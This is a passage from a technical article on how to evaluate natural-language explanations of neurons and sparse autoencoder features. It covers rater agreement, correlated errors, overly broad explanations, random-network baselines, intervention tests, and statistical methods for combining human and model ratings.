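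The algebra shows why. Let $e$ be each rater's error rate and $s$ the share of texts that both get wrong. Each rater is wrong alone on a share $e-s$, and the raters disagree only on those texts. With balanced labels,

$$\kappa = \frac{1-2(e-s)-0.5}{0.5} = 1-4(e-s)$$

If the mistakes are independent, $s$ is $e^2$ and the formula becomes $(1-2e)^2$, as before. If the raters share more of their mistakes while $e$ stays the same, $s$ rises and so does kappa.

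When two raters give different answers to a yes-or-no question that has a right answer, one of them must be wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their rate of disagreement. Even perfect agreement puts no upper limit on their error rate, because both raters can give the same wrong answer.

Adding raters helps less when they make the same mistakes. If three raters are each wrong 10 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong on about 3 percent of texts. If half of each rater's mistakes are common to all three, the majority is wrong on about 6 percent, and adding more raters with the same blind spot cannot bring that below 5 percent. This much overlap is realistic, since in *C²R* people probably repeated at least two-thirds of GPT-5-mini's mistakes when predicting activations.

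### Strong activations and broad explanations

Raters can make the same error because of the texts they are shown. If they see only a feature's strongest activations, they can't tell whether an explanation is too broad. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate this with six images (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that activates on pets.

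| Explanation | Recall: share of activating images that match | Precision: share of matching images that activate |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 67% | 100% |
| Pet | 100% | 100% |
| Animal | 100% | 50% |

Raters who see only the two dogs and the cat will all accept "animal". It fits those images but is a poor explanation of the neuron. Oikarinen and colleagues show that this common design measures only recall.

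Random non-activating texts don't necessarily solve the problem. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* included a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) recounts that an explanation covering every "stop" still got a high score. Suppose that 100 texts out of 100,000 contain one of the two phrases and another 100 contain "stop" in some other phrase. The broad explanation fits all the activating texts and only 0.1 percent of the others, so its balanced accuracy is 0.9995, even though half the texts it fits don't activate the feature. A detection test with 100 random non-activating texts would include a text with "stop" in some other phrase only about one time in ten.

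To test 18 ways of scoring explanations, Oikarinen and colleagues randomly doubled the number of inputs that counted as matching a correct explanation, which should lower a sound score. Recall didn't fall for any neuron, and balanced accuracy fell noticeably for only 54 percent. Pearson correlation fell for nearly all neurons when the sample was random, but for only 60 percent when half the sample consisted of top activations, as in the usual simulation score. Only five of the 18 scores passed both this test and a corresponding test for explanations that are too narrow: correlation on a random sample, cosine similarity, F1 and two related measures.

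The choice of dataset can also mislead a whole panel. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to represent one simple concept, judging by the sentences that activated it most in one dataset, and an unrelated concept in another. If two panels each saw only one of these datasets, the raters within each panel could agree perfectly while the panels reached different conclusions.

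*Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) found that automatic methods tend to produce broad explanations, and proposed testing explanations on non-activating sentences that closely resemble the activating ones. Instructions for model raters can also help catch broad explanations. The prompt in *SAEVerbalizer* tells the rater to be conservative about vague explanations such as "things", "terms" or "important words". But instructions affect every rater who follows them. This prompt also discourages broad lists, which makes sense when the aim is to find features with a single meaning. If researchers used it to grade accuracy, raters might agree in marking down a correct explanation of a feature with several meanings.

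### One label for many features

An explanation can fit a feature well and still not distinguish it from other features. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) reanalyzed short labels that experts had written for 722 features of two language models. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82.1 percent of the features shared a label with at least one other feature. They gave the label "plural nouns" to 101 features in 18 layers. Their notes show that these features differ. For example, one activates in algebra and another in several languages.

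Two raters who agree that "plural nouns" fits one of these features may both be right, but their agreement doesn't show which of the 101 features they are looking at, or that the label captures what is distinctive about it. McCann calculates that knowing only a feature's label leaves a reader, on average, with the equivalent of about seven equally likely candidates.

That figure may not apply to other dictionaries. Most of the common labels concern grammatical number or gender, so the experts evidently described many features from the same small area. McCann expects even more repetition among labels written by language models, but hasn't tested this. Some repetition may be accurate, since a network can represent the same concept in several layers.

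Detection scores can't reveal the problem, because each score concerns one feature at a time. McCann proposes a discrimination score that compares a feature with others that activate on similar texts. The rater sees the feature's explanation and two texts, one that activates only that feature and one that activates one of the others but not that feature. The rater should give the first text the higher rating. If the explanation "plural nouns" fits both texts equally well, the expected score is 0.5, the same as guessing.

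### When confident explanations fail

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) showed that an explanation can score highly and still be far from accurate. They took 300 GPT-4 explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons, all with simulation scores of at least 0.8. For each one, they collected sentences containing words that matched the explanation and sentences containing words that activated the neuron. Only 64 percent of the matching words activated the neuron, and only 50 percent of the activating words matched the explanation. One neuron, explained as "days of the week", activated on a sentence about Wednesday but not on one about Thursday, and also activated on a sentence about Philadelphia.

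Among these 300 explanations, the simulation score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, which combines precision and recall, so an explanation that scored 0.95 was no more reliable than one that scored 0.80. Simulation scores may still be useful in general, since the sample included only high-scoring explanations and a narrow range of scores lowers correlations.

Huang and colleagues then tested whether the neurons affected the model's output in the way the explanations implied. For example, the model completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. They replaced a neuron's activation with the one it has when the prompt mentions 2000. If the neuron represents the year, the answer should change to 2001. They ran similar tests on groups of neurons for numbers, verbs, times and places. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their explanations had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random, and far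 less than neurons whose measured activations matched the relevant words.

GPT-2 XL is an old model, and single neurons are harder to explain than sparse autoencoder features. But later work has found a similar gap for these features:

- **Activation without effect.** In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), AI agents searched for a feature related to Portuguese. Three agents chose one that switched the model's answers into fluent Portuguese when strengthened. Four others, including Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, chose features whose activations were also associated with Portuguese but which had no such effect on any of six prompts.
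- **Effects that vary.** *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) studied a feature whose top texts were disclaimers by an AI about itself. Strengthening it further produced a qualitatively different kind of text. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) argues that researchers should compare a feature's effects across contexts, because one intervention may not be typical.
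- **Cues mistaken for concepts.** Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, inserted tokens into texts and had a language model help build counterexamples for features that seemed to represent reasoning. They found no genuine reasoning features.

Raters who read only activating texts would have had little chance of noticing any of this. They could all correctly say that "Portuguese text" fits a feature but wrongly expect that strengthening it makes the model write Portuguese. They could also agree that a feature is uninterpretable when it isn't, since Paulo and colleagues found that scoring explanations by the effects of interventions identifies some interpretable features that activation-based scores miss.

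### Good explanations of random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models from the Pythia family and on copies with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider in the smallest models.

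The scores did carry some information, since they dropped almost to chance when Heap and colleagues fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token. The random networks did well because they still process the same word consistently, so a feature can activate on that word alone. One feature in an untrained network activated on "papers", and its explanation correctly named that word even though the network hadn't learned a concept.

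Heap and colleagues found a difference between trained and random networks that average scores don't show, so they don't conclude that the features of both are equally empty. In later layers of the trained models, features activated on a wider variety of tokens, and some of these more complex features still had good explanations. In the random networks, features mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

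Agreement between raters could also hide the difference between a trained network and a random one, or even reverse it. Raters should agree more easily about an explanation like "the word 'papers'" than about one that describes an abstract theme. If the random network has more single-word features, a panel might have a higher kappa on it than on the trained one. High agreement supports the claim that an explanation describes a pattern in the texts, but it isn't evidence that the network learned the pattern.

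In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model and restricted the autoencoder instead. In one version, the autoencoder's directions had to stay close to their random starting values. Its explanations scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder, and the two were also about equal on a test of how well they could edit facts by intervention (0.73 and 0.72). So even success on an intervention test doesn't guarantee that the directions are meaningful.

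The directions were only partly random, because training could move them until their cosine similarity with their starting values fell to 0.8. At that limit, a direction of length 1 has a learned component of length 0.6 at right angles to the original. With completely fixed directions, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. With random activation patterns, only about 30 percent of features had explanations that scored above 0.7. The stricter versions therefore showed some benefit from training.

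### Human judgment or measurements?

Researchers disagree about what should count as the right answer. Some treat human judgment as the standard because explanations are for people. By that standard, an explanation that predicts every activation still fails if nobody can understand it. Studies that validate automated scores by their correlation with human grades implicitly rely on this view.

On the other view, an explanation should match the network's behavior. For Oikarinen and colleagues, a good explanation lets people predict which inputs cause high activation and which don't, so measurements can prove a rater wrong. Huang and colleagues warn that without such tests, researchers may adopt "incorrect (but perhaps intuitive and appealing) explanations".

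Both views are right about different claims, and a study should use the standard that suits the claim it makes.

| Claim | Suitable standard |
|---|---|
| A text fits an explanation | Careful human readers |
| People can understand and use an explanation | People's performance on a task that requires it |
| An explanation describes when a feature activates | Measured activations, including on near-miss texts |
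| An explanation describes a feature's effect on the output | Interventions in several contexts |
| The network learned the feature in training | Comparison with a randomized network |

Activations are the wrong standard for the first claim, as in the film buff example, but for the third claim they outweigh even a unanimous panel. Interventions also have limits. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that a direction that reliably changes the output may mix several concepts, so successful steering doesn't prove that the model uses the direction to represent the concept it is named after.

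Measurements don't remove human error either, because somebody still has to decide which inputs match the explanation. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) had crowdworkers say whether a concept appeared in an image, then compared their labels with the neuron's activations. This is a sensible division of work, but the workers were wrong on about 13 percent of labels, even for clear concepts such as "lizard". For a rare concept, a single worker's false positives would far outnumber the true positives.

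Nine workers labeled each image in that test. If their mistakes were independent, the majority would be wrong on only about three images in 1,000. The paper's method for combining labels assumes that workers err at random, but a half-hidden lizard or a lizard-like newt could mislead most of them at once.

### Checks with known answers

Researchers can find shared mistakes by mixing in items whose answers they know. Raters shouldn't be able to tell which items these are.

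The simplest control is to shuffle the explanations, so that raters grade each feature with an explanation written for another. If raters pass 80 percent of the real explanations and 60 percent of the shuffled ones, most of the passes are weak evidence of quality, however well the raters agree. Huang and colleagues used random pairings as a baseline for their test. For single neurons, the average F1 was 0.56 for real explanations and zero for random ones. When they trained a simple classifier on the activations of 16 neurons, the real explanations reached 0.73, but random groups of neurons scored almost as high, at 0.69.

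Most shuffled explanations are easy to reject because they have nothing to do with the feature. Researchers can plant subtler errors by taking an explanation that predicts activations well and making it too broad, too narrow or slightly wrong. The narrow explanation of the buffer feature would work well for this, since it sounds convincing but misses the film buffs. A rater who sees only chemical buffers and buffer zones can't catch the error, so this check also tests whether raters see the right texts.

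Near-miss texts test whether raters apply an explanation precisely. For the "don't stop" feature, these would include "the bus stop" and "stop at the corner". Researchers can check ratings against measured activations to see whether the explanation predicts the feature. To see whether raters read the explanation correctly, researchers need to choose texts where its wording leaves no doubt about the right rating.

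In the last layer of an image classifier, each neuron stands for one class, so the correct explanation is the name of the class. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng used such neurons to test whether scoring methods rank correct explanations above wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing is close to 0, correlation over a random sample averaged 0.88, recall averaged 0.67, and correlation over a mix of top and random inputs averaged 0.66. But these neurons are unusually easy to describe, so a method that works on them may still fail on features in the middle of a network.

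Researchers can also use items with known answers to test directly whether raters' mistakes are independent. If two raters each get 15 of 100 control items wrong, they should both be wrong on about two by chance. If they are both wrong on ten, their mistakes are strongly related, and an error rate inferred from kappa will be far too low. The same test works for a person and a model, or for two models from the same company.

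A handful of control items is too few. A rater would have to catch all of about 60 planted errors to show a long-run miss rate of at most one in 20. The planted errors should also resemble the ones that explainers make. Raters who reject "types of cheese" for the buffer feature show they are paying attention, but they might still accept an explanation that is slightly too broad.

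## How can human and model ratings be combined?

A model that fails a replacement test can still save people a lot of work. Researchers can have people rate some of the explanations and use those ratings to correct or supplement the model's. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) recommends treating automatic scores as a way to cut the cost of human annotation.

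### Correcting an average

Suppose a model rates 10,000 explanations and passes 70 percent of them. People rate a random 200 of the same explanations and pass 60 percent, while the model passes 72 percent of those 200. The model's pass rate is 12 points too high on the shared explanations, so the corrected pass rate for all 10,000 is 70 − 12 = 58 percent.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) call this method prediction-powered inference. If $m$ is a model rating and $h$ a human one, the estimate is

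$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(h_j - m_j)$$

with $N$ = 10,000 and $n$ = 200. The result is lower than the people's own 60 percent because the model found the 200 explanations slightly better than the rest. The estimate is unbiased however bad the model is. A model that passed everything would contribute 100 percent and a correction of −40 points, which gives back the human figure of 60 percent.

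The model's mistakes do affect precision. Suppose the 200 ratings break down like this:

| | Person passes | Person fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Model passes** | 112 | 32 |
| **Model fails** | 8 | 48 |

The two disagree on 40 explanations, or 20 percent. The difference $h - m$ is −1 for 32 explanations, +1 for eight and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.20 − 0.12² = 0.186. The standard error of the corrected rate is

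$$\sqrt{\frac{0.186}{200} + \frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{10{,}000}} = 0.031$$

or 3.1 points. The 200 human ratings alone have a standard error of $\sqrt{0.60 \times 0.40/200}$, or 3.5 points. Ten thousand model ratings have therefore added about as much precision as 50 more human ratings would have.

If the model and the people disagreed on more than about 25 percent of the subset, the correction would be less precise than ignoring the model. A refinement avoids this by giving the model a weight $\lambda$:

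$$\hat{\theta}_\lambda = \bar{h} + \lambda(\bar{m}_{\text{all}} - \bar{m}_{\text{subset}})$$

A weight of 1 gives the original correction, and a weight of 0 uses only the human ratings. The best weight depends on how closely the human and model ratings vary together. Here it is about 0.62, which gives an estimate of 58.8 percent with a standard error of 2.8 points. In the next table, the pass rates stay the same and the disagreement varies.

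| Disagreement on the subset | Standard error, weight of 1 | Standard error, best weight | Human ratings needed for the same precision without a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 2.3 points | 2.3 points | 470 |
| 20% | 3.1 points | 2.8 points | 300 |
| 30% | 3.8 points | 3.2 points | 230 |
| 40% | 4.4 points | 3.4 points | 200 |

Adding model ratings to human ratings helps little unless the two agree closely. With few human ratings, it can make the estimate worse, because researchers have to use those same ratings to estimate the best weight for the model ratings. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for normally distributed ratings, combining them helps only if the correlation between human and model ratings exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, where $n$ is the number of human ratings. This threshold is 0.07 for 200 human ratings but 0.24 for 20. The paper also finds that using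 the same ratings to choose the weight and calculate the confidence interval tends to make the interval too narrow. Splitting the human ratings in half and using each half to set the weight for the other solves this, but raises the required correlation for 20 ratings to 0.35.

The correction also assumes that the human-rated subset is a random sample of the whole. If researchers choose explanations to cover low, middle and high scores, they have to reweight those explanations before applying the correction. A comparison of two dictionaries needs a separate human-rated subset for each. In the earlier example of raters who were lenient towards dictionary B, a single correction would subtract 3.5 points from both pass rates and leave B wrongly ahead.

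### How many human ratings does a model save?

When model ratings are plentiful, they reduce the number of human ratings needed by a share roughly equal to the squared correlation between human and model ratings (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026, *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*). In the example above, the correlation is 0.58 and its square is 0.34, so about 130 human ratings with the model are as informative as 200 without it. For yes-or-no ratings, no other unbiased method can do better in large samples.

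In *C²R*, human and model feature scores have a correlation of 0.74, despite the 97.3 percent match. By the rule, GPT-5-mini would therefore save only about 55 percent of the human work of estimating an average score. With the individual annotators' correlations, the saving would range from 40 to 74 percent.

Gao and colleagues show that when researchers compare two explainers on the same features, the saving depends on how well the difference between the two model scores correlates with the difference between the two human scores. This correlation can be much lower than the one between the scores themselves. In Landesberg's data on chatbot answers, the correlation fell from 0.47 overall to 0.27 within prompts. The squares are 0.22 and 0.07, so a model that appears to save a fifth of the work might save only a fourteenth.

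The reduction in human labels may also be limited when the explainer is as capable as the rater. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that for yes-or-no scores, if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction can cut the number of human labels by more than half. In their experiments, larger reductions appeared only when the strongest models judged much weaker ones.

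Dorner and colleagues also show why a model's ratings need some correction even when agreement looks good. A model that agrees with people on 80 percent of the items can give a pass rate up to 20 points too high or too low, depending on whether its mistakes cancel out. The 12-point error in the example is within that range.

An older correction, named after Rogan and Gladen, starts from the model's error rates. In the example, the model passes 93.3 percent of the explanations that people pass and fails 60 percent of those that people fail. If the true pass rate is $p$, the model should pass $0.933p + 0.40(1-p)$ of all the explanations. Setting this equal to 0.70 gives $p$ = 0.56. The standard error is about 5 points, which is worse than using the human ratings alone. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare the two approaches mathematically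 and identify conditions under which prediction-powered estimates are more precise. The older method is still useful if the human-rated explanations aren't a random sample, for instance because researchers chose equal numbers of good and bad ones, provided the model has the same error rates on the full set.

### Crowdworkers and a model rating image neurons

Correcting the average doesn't change any individual label. In the example, people rejected 32 of the 144 explanations that the model passed, but the correction doesn't show which of the other 9,800 are bad. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) combines human and model judgments image by image. The paper is the final version of their 2025 paper on crowdsourcing, with a larger validation test and revised figures.

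One study compared five methods for explaining neurons in two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16. An explanation's score is the correlation between the neuron's activations and people's judgments of which images contain the named concept. Collecting three ratings for each of 50,000 images would cost about $600 per explanation.

A small random sample of images will often miss the concept being tested, because most concepts are rare. If 50 of the 50,000 images show a lizard, five out of six random samples of 180 images will contain no lizard. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore used SigLIP, a model that takes little compute and estimates how well a text fits an image, to choose which images people see. Their procedure more often draws the most informative images, which are mostly those that activate the neuron strongly and seem to show the concept. It draws a fifth of the sample at random,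 in case SigLIP has missed the concept in some images. An image that was ten times as likely to be drawn counts a tenth as much in the score.

In this step, SigLIP is used only to choose which images people rate, so a poor guess makes the score less precise but does not bias it. For concepts that SigLIP could barely recognize, the guided sample was about as accurate as a random one. For those it recognized almost perfectly, the typical error in the score fell from 68 to 9 percent of the true value. Overall, Oikarinen and colleagues needed about one-thirteenth as many images for the same accuracy.

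### Weighing noisy ratings against a model's guess

The crowdworkers made many mistakes. In a validation test with ten neurons, 600 images per neuron and nine workers per image, about 23 percent of their ratings differed from the dataset's own labels, compared with 13 percent in the 2025 version.

A majority vote is one way to handle this, but it ignores how likely the concept was in the first place. Bayesian aggregation starts with a prior, the probability that the image contains the concept before anyone has rated it, and updates it with each rating. If every worker is wrong 23 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, then

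$$\text{odds after rating} = \text{prior odds} \times \left(\frac{0.77}{0.23}\right)^{\text{yes votes} - \text{no votes}}$$

Each yes multiplies the odds by 3.35 and each no divides them by the same number. The prior can be the same for every image, such as 5 percent, or it can be SigLIP's estimate for that image. With three workers, the probability that the concept is present comes out as follows:

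| Yes votes out of three | Prior of 5% | Prior of 50% | Prior of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 3% | 19% |
| 1 | 2% | 23% | 73% |
| 2 | 15% | 77% | 97% |
| 3 | 66% | 97% | 99.7% |

For a rare concept, two yes votes out of three are more likely to be mistakes than correct, even though they would win a majority vote. The last column shows the risk of using a model's output as the prior. If SigLIP gives a 90 percent probability that the concept is present, one yes vote outweighs two no votes. The 2025 version allowed priors as low as 0.1 percent, at which even three yes votes raise the probability to only 4 percent, so a prior that is confidently wrong can override a unanimous panel. However, the method reduced the number of ratings needed per image by a factor of about three.

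The assumption that workers make independent mistakes is doubtful. By the earlier formula, workers who are wrong on a random 23 percent of images should have a kappa of at most 0.29, but Fleiss' kappa in the validation test was 0.395. Shared mistakes would explain the higher value, though so could errors that mostly went in one direction or wrong labels in the dataset. A classic method estimates how often each rater misses true cases and accepts false ones, and *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) extends it to also estimate how hard each item is. In the neuron study, a model that let the error rate vary by image did slightly worse than the simple one, perhaps because nine ratings are too few to estimate an image's difficulty.

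Agreement was even lower in the main study, with a kappa of 0.274 for ResNet-50 and 0.191 for ViT-B-16. Three of the authors reached 0.774 on the validation neurons. Careless workers explain part of that gap, but some explanations also gave raters little information for judging which images matched. For example, one method sometimes produced "Undetermined Selectivity", which doesn't describe anything an image could contain.

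### What the human ratings bought

The main study covered 100 neurons from each classifier and five explanations per neuron. Three workers rated each of 180 images for every explanation, which cost $2.16 per explanation and $2,160 in total. Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that reaching the same accuracy with random images and majority votes would have cost about $90,000.

They also used the validation data to ask when people are worth paying at all. The answer depends on the number of human evaluations per neuron and explanation, where one evaluation is one person rating one image:

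| Human evaluations | Approximate cost | Most accurate approach |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | Under $0.40 | SigLIP alone |
| 100 to 1,000 | $0.40 to $4 | Human ratings with SigLIP as the prior |
| More than 1,000 | Over $4 | Human ratings alone |

SigLIP alone was as accurate as 800 human evaluations without a model prior. It can label all 50,000 images, so its scores have no sampling error, while a small human study has a lot. With enough human ratings, that advantage disappears and the model's mistakes become the larger source of error. The main study used 540 evaluations per explanation, which is in the range where combining human and model ratings worked best.

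These thresholds come from ten neurons whose explanations were names of ordinary image categories, which SigLIP recognizes well. People might outperform the model at much lower thresholds for abstract text features, or if the raters were better paid and more careful.

The table shows the average scores in the main study under three ways of combining the ratings. "Fixed" means that every image has the same prior.

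| Explanation method | ResNet-50: majority | Fixed | SigLIP | ViT-B-16: majority | Fixed | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.122 | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.121 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.098 | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.104 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.075 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.083 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.083 | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.072 | 0.056 | 0.126 |

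Linear Explanations came first in all six columns. CLIP-Dissect was always second on ViT-B-16, and MAIA was always last on ResNet-50. The other rankings varied more. On ViT-B-16, MAIA was last without SigLIP's prior and third with it.

The winning method's first place is also less secure than its six wins suggest. It uses SigLIP to write its explanations, so a SigLIP prior may favor it. Its lead over CLIP-Dissect was statistically significant on both classifiers with the SigLIP prior, but on neither with the fixed prior (p = 0.06 and 0.43). Researchers who use a model as a prior should therefore choose one that wasn't used to produce the explanations, and also report the human-only result.

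### Sending unclear cases to people

Another way to divide the work is to let the model rate the clear cases and send the rest to people. A case might count as unclear if the model gives it a middling probability or if two different models disagree. Running the same model again is a poor test because it can repeat its mistakes, as Tiwari's judges did.

When some explanations are routed to people, the model's agreement figure covers only the explanations it still rates. Suppose a model agrees with people on 85 percent of 8,000 clear explanations and 60 percent of 2,000 unclear ones, or 80 percent overall. If people take over the unclear ones, the researchers can correctly report 85 percent agreement on the explanations the model rates, but the model hasn't improved and the figure doesn't apply to the whole dictionary. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026)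 describes a guarantee with the same restriction: given that the model evaluates a case, the probability that it agrees with a human is above a chosen level.

The final ratings may hardly improve either. If two people would agree on only 65 percent of the unclear explanations, the final ratings would match a new person's on 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 65 = 81 percent of the whole set. That is one point more than the model alone, and it would require 2,000 human ratings. Routing works well when a case is hard for the model but easy for people. If an explanation is vague, people will disagree about it too, and rewriting it is a better use of their time.

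Routing also misses confident mistakes. If a model rates a too-broad explanation as good with high confidence, no person will see it. To catch such mistakes, researchers can also send people a random sample of the clear cases, weight each group by its share of the dictionary, and correct the pass rate as before. There is little reason to concentrate human ratings on unclear cases for this correction. With 200 human ratings in this example, the most precise split would be about 140 clear explanations and 60 unclear ones. If the model's mistakes roughly cancel out, that split would lower the standard error only from 3.2 to 3.1 points.
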